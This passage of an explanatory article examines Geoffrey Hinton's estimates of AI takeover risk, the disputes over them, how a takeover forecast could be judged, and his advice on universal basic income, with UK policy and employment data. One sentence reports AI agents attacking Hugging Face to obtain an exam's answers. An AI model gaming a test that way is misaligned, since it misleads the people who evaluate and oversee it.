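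Within days, news reports began attributing the number to other people. 凤凰网, working from a Business Insider report, credited it to Coxon. The News International named Hubinger correctly but then wrote that Hinton had told the BBC the probability was over 10%, although the words it quoted were about "a 10% chance". By October, 字母榜 had attributed a risk "above 10%" to Hinton without mentioning Hubinger. The estimate was Hubinger's alone. Hinton found something close to it reasonable, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A reader who saw all three reports could wrongly conclude that three experts had made separate estimates.

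Hinton's answer was still more alarming than it looked. He had previously given 10 to 20% over 30 years, and now he accepted 10% over ten years. If the risk were spread evenly over the 30 years, the older figure would be only about 3 to 7% per decade. He may have accepted the new figure partly out of politeness to the colleague who gave it, but the increase fits with his shorter timelines.

### Huang's objection

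Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, criticized Hinton's 10 to 20% figure in September 2026. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that it was "not grounded on science" or on research, and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Scribner reports that he also called such predictions hurtful because they could scare young people out of going to college. He added that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

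Huang is right that there is no measurement behind the number. Hinton had said so himself, to CBS in 2025 and again to CNN in August 2026, when he said there wasn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. But low estimates lack that evidence too. 字母榜 reports that Huang puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at zero, which is also a subjective probability, and a much more confident one. In that account, Hinton replied that everyone is going by intuition and that people's intuitions tend to match their economic interests. Huang's company sells the chips AI runs on, so the remark was pointed, but it doesn't show that Huang is wrong.

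The criticism of his record has some merit. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years, and he told Newsnight in January 2026 that he had been off by a factor of two or perhaps three. He has also erred in the other direction, and said in 2025 that AI had developed faster than he expected. Both errors are little evidence about the odds of a takeover, and it is too early to judge the Newsnight forecast.

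He mainly defended the number as a way to convey that the risk is serious. If you were told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said to the Guardian, "you wouldn't get on the bus". That is a good reason for caution, and it would be just as good at 5% or 20%. But if "10 to 20%" mainly means "serious", we can learn little from the difference between 10% and 20%, and even less from small changes between interviews. The comparison also leaves out the reasons to accept the risk, which include the gains in medicine and education that Hinton himself expects from AI.

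Axios says that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but outside it sounds like a safety official's warning about an aircraft. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures because a high number might mean either that people can't prevent a catastrophe or that they could but won't, and those call for very different responses. Hinton seems closer to the second view. He told Kennedy that people could still do many things to prevent extinction but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

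### What would count as the forecast coming true?

Hinton did not define "confront" or "trying", so the Newsnight forecast has no agreed test. A strict test might require that AI systems, without being told to, try to take control of decisions that belong to governments or other major institutions, on a scale that forces people to respond. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fails that test, because the agents were trying to get the answers to an exam. It also came three years before the start of Hinton's five-to-20-year range.

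On the looser reading, people only have to face the possibility of a takeover attempt, and the forecast has arguably come true already, even if no AI has yet tried to take over. In October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

Some cases would be hard to classify under either reading. If a general orders an AI to seize power, the attempt is the general's. If a company finds a model planning a takeover and deletes it, people may disagree about whether the model had attempted one. If AI gained control so quietly that nobody noticed, nobody would have confronted anything, so the forecast as worded could be false even though the worst outcome had happened.

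Even a clear result would reveal little about Hinton's judgement. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5, like Hinton's, scores 0.25 whatever happens. A sceptic who said 0.01 would score 0.0001 if no attempt came and 0.98 if one did, so the result would test the sceptic's forecast far more than Hinton's.

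The forecast should also change as time passes. If Hinton's half is spread evenly over the 15 years and nothing has happened by the end of 2036, the chance of an attempt in the remaining years falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one in three. On the conditional reading, time starts to count only when smarter AI arrives, and if it hasn't arrived by 2044, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

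## Why did he recommend a basic income, and what came of it?

Hinton's advice to Downing Street concerned job losses. AI could leave many people without work even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. A universal basic income would share out some of the gains from AI, but it would not make a takeover less likely.

### The economic argument

Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer complaints, and AI lets each of them answer twice as many. If the number of complaints stays the same, the company needs only 50 people. The wages it saves go to its shareholders, or to its customers if competition forces prices down. The 50 people who lose their jobs gain almost nothing unless they find other work or the state supports them. Hinton expected this to happen to routine jobs across the economy.

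The weakest step is the assumption that the amount of work stays the same. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, partly depending on how much more of its output people want. People don't want more complaints to deal with, but they might buy far more legal advice at half the price. The economists also point out that employment held up and real wages rose in earlier waves of technology because people can do so many different things. That protection weakens if AI becomes better than people at nearly all intellectual work, as Hinton expects. Physical work would last longer, which is why he recommended plumbing.

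Supporters of basic income also have an argument that should appeal to business owners. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford's point that most consumers get their purchasing power from wages. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies that have automated their work will lose customers.

Some of the richest people in technology now favour such payments. According to Mureithi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the public to own part of the extra output from AI. Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that robotics and AI were the path to "abundance for all". He has suggested a "universal high income" but, according to Fortune (2026), has said little about what it would look like. Hinton also expects abundance, but he thinks the owners will keep most of it unless governments intervene.

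### The advice and the reply

Hinton did not say when or how he had advised the "people in Downing Street", who could be anyone from the prime minister to a junior adviser. He also did not say how much the payment would be, which taxes would fund it or which benefits it would replace. HRreview wrote that he had "called for the government to introduce" a UBI, which is stronger than telling officials that it was a good idea.

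The government replied that it had "no plans to introduce a universal basic income" but neither confirmed nor denied that Hinton had advised it. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, called a general election five days after the interview and lost it in July, so the government Hinton had apparently advised had only seven weeks left in office.

### What would it cost?

HRreview summarised the standard objections: a UBI could be prohibitively expensive, take money from public services and still fail to reduce poverty. The cost is easy to estimate for a modest payment. The UK had about 54 million adults at the time of the interview, and £100 a week for each of them comes to

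54 million × £100 × 52 = £280.8 billion a year.

That is about twice what the state pension cost in 2024–25. Every extra million adults would add £5.2 billion.

This is the gross cost, before any tax rise or saving on other benefits. Supporters answer that the tax system would take the money back from people who do not need it. Suppose personal incomes total £1.4 trillion and the government funds the whole scheme with a new tax of 20p on every pound. Someone who earns £15,000 pays £3,000 and receives £5,200, a gain of £2,200. Someone on £26,000 breaks even, and someone on £60,000 loses £6,800. Much of the £280 billion goes back to the people who paid it, so the amount that moves from richer to poorer people is far smaller.

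Workers would still pay more tax on each extra pound they earned. An employee on the basic rate paid 28p in income tax and national insurance on that pound in 2024, and would pay 48p after the 20p rise. Higher rates might discourage work, in which case 20p would not raise enough.

Supporters reply that the present system discourages work too. Lee (2026), in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, argues that withdrawing means-tested benefits as people's circumstances improve creates perverse incentives. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, falls by 55p for each extra pound of take-home pay above any work allowance. A UBI does not shrink as earnings rise, but the tax that pays for it falls on almost everyone who works.

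The poverty objection is harder to answer if the payment is £100 a week. In 2024–25 a single person aged 25 or over received about £91 a week in basic Universal Credit, and many claimants got more for rent, children or disability. If a UBI replaced all of that, some of the poorest people would lose money. If the government kept the extra payments, it would also keep much of the means-testing that supporters want to abolish. A higher payment would avoid this choice, but £200 a week would cost over £560 billion.

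### The American cash trial

The best evidence on how people respond to regular cash comes from a trial that Altman helped to fund. The research group OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the effects on work in a 2024 working paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*.

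The people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, the recipients' own income was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so they gave up roughly 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. The recipients also spent about $310 a month more than the control group, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport.

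Most people kept working, but they worked less. Both sides can cite these results, but the trial can't show whether a national scheme would work. The money came from outside, so nobody in the trial paid higher taxes to fund it. A thousand people across two states are too few to affect wages or rents, whereas payments to a whole country might change both. Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason not to give up a career.

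The trial is even further from the future Hinton had in mind, because it measured whether people given cash choose to work less when jobs are available. If AI has taken the jobs, it is no longer much of a problem if fewer people look for work. The important questions are then whether the payment is enough to live on and whether the government can keep collecting the money to fund it.

No other trial provides the missing evidence. London Assembly (2025) noted that no trial anywhere had paid all citizens, and that people increasingly dropped the word "universal" for that reason. The only active British trial at the time was in Wales, where the government had chosen 500 people who had been in care to receive £1,600 a month. They were a small group with particular needs, and the payment was about four times the one in the cost example.

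### Did Hinton change his mind?

In 2018, Hinton was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He expected AI to take over more and more routine tasks, but said of a future AI assistant that "it's not going to replace you". By May 2024 he thought AI would replace many people, so he was recommending a universal basic income. His view changed after he concluded from large language models that AI was advancing faster than he had thought.

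In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. He blamed capitalism, not the technology. He said a UBI "won't deal with human dignity", because people get a sense of worth from their jobs.

Hinton can believe that cash will not restore dignity and still think people who lose their jobs should get it. He had made the same reservation on Newsnight while recommending the payment. In 2025 the reservation was the part that made news, and out of context it sounds as though he had given up on a basic income.

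It is less clear that dignity requires a job. Retired people live on regular payments without losing their dignity, although most of them worked first and their friends have usually stopped working too. Lee doubts that employment, education and training adequately capture what it means to take part in society. The American trial cannot settle the question, because its participants could still get jobs.

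### British policy since 2024

The official position stayed the same after the government changed in July 2024. A year later, an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions to assess what trials abroad meant for employment and poverty. The minister Alison McGovern gave no assessment and replied that the department was not considering UBI as an alternative social security system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Basic Income* (2025).

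Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, was more open to the idea early in 2026. He told the Financial Times that the changes AI brought would be "bumpy" and that the government might have to give workers in disrupted industries a soft landing. Eastern Eye reports that when the newspaper asked whether people in government were discussing a UBI, he said they were "definitely talking about it". This seems to be the closest any minister has come to Hinton's advice, but Stockwood's aim was narrower. He suggested some form of UBI or lifelong support to help people retrain when their jobs disappear, whereas Hinton doubted there would be enough jobs to retrain for.

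Supporters of a basic income grew more hopeful when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. As mayor of Greater Manchester he had given the keynote talks at basic income events in 2022 and 2023. In Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?*, one of the organisers, Sam Gregory of UBI Lab Manchester, urged him to let towns and cities run pilots.

So far his government has focused on training and research. In a written answer on 16 November, the work and pensions minister Andrew Western listed £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute and an ambition to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030 (UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026)). The department has not prepared for mass unemployment in its budget forecasts. Stephen Timms said in October that it had done no specific exercise to model AI's effect on the number of Universal Credit claimants up to 2029–30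 (UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026)).

The next welfare reform also points away from a UBI. Alan Milburn, a former Labour cabinet minister, has proposed a Youth Allowance that comes with obligations, and Lee complains that Milburn's income floor would still be means-tested. The government said on 30 November that it agreed with the core principles of Milburn's review and planned a White Paper and legislation for 2027 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A proposal from Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, comes closer to Hinton's concern about who owns the gains. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Byrne argues for a National AI Dividend Fund, which would help to build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. The fund is not government policy.

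### Is AI removing jobs?

In the same November answer, Western wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". That is a fair summary of total employment, but it leaves out what may be happening to young people.

The most detailed figures come from the US, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month through the records of the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models are best suited to. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

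Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect from Hinton's argument.

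However, the gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and much less from people losing their jobs. A graduate who never got a first job would get no redundancy pay but would receive a UBI. They could also get Universal Credit if their income and savings were low enough.

The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

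Remote work may also explain the fall in entry-level employment, because it makes junior staff harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler on job postings and new hires in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did. But the jobs people can do from home tend to be the ones AI can do (the correlation is 0.7), so the two effects are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for remote work. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-running mismatch of skills.

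In October, 52% of British finance chiefs said in a Deloitte survey that they expected AI to reduce their headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Companies do not always carry out such plans. None of this research tests the other half of Hinton's argument, that the gains will go to the rich, since payroll records do not show who receives the profits.
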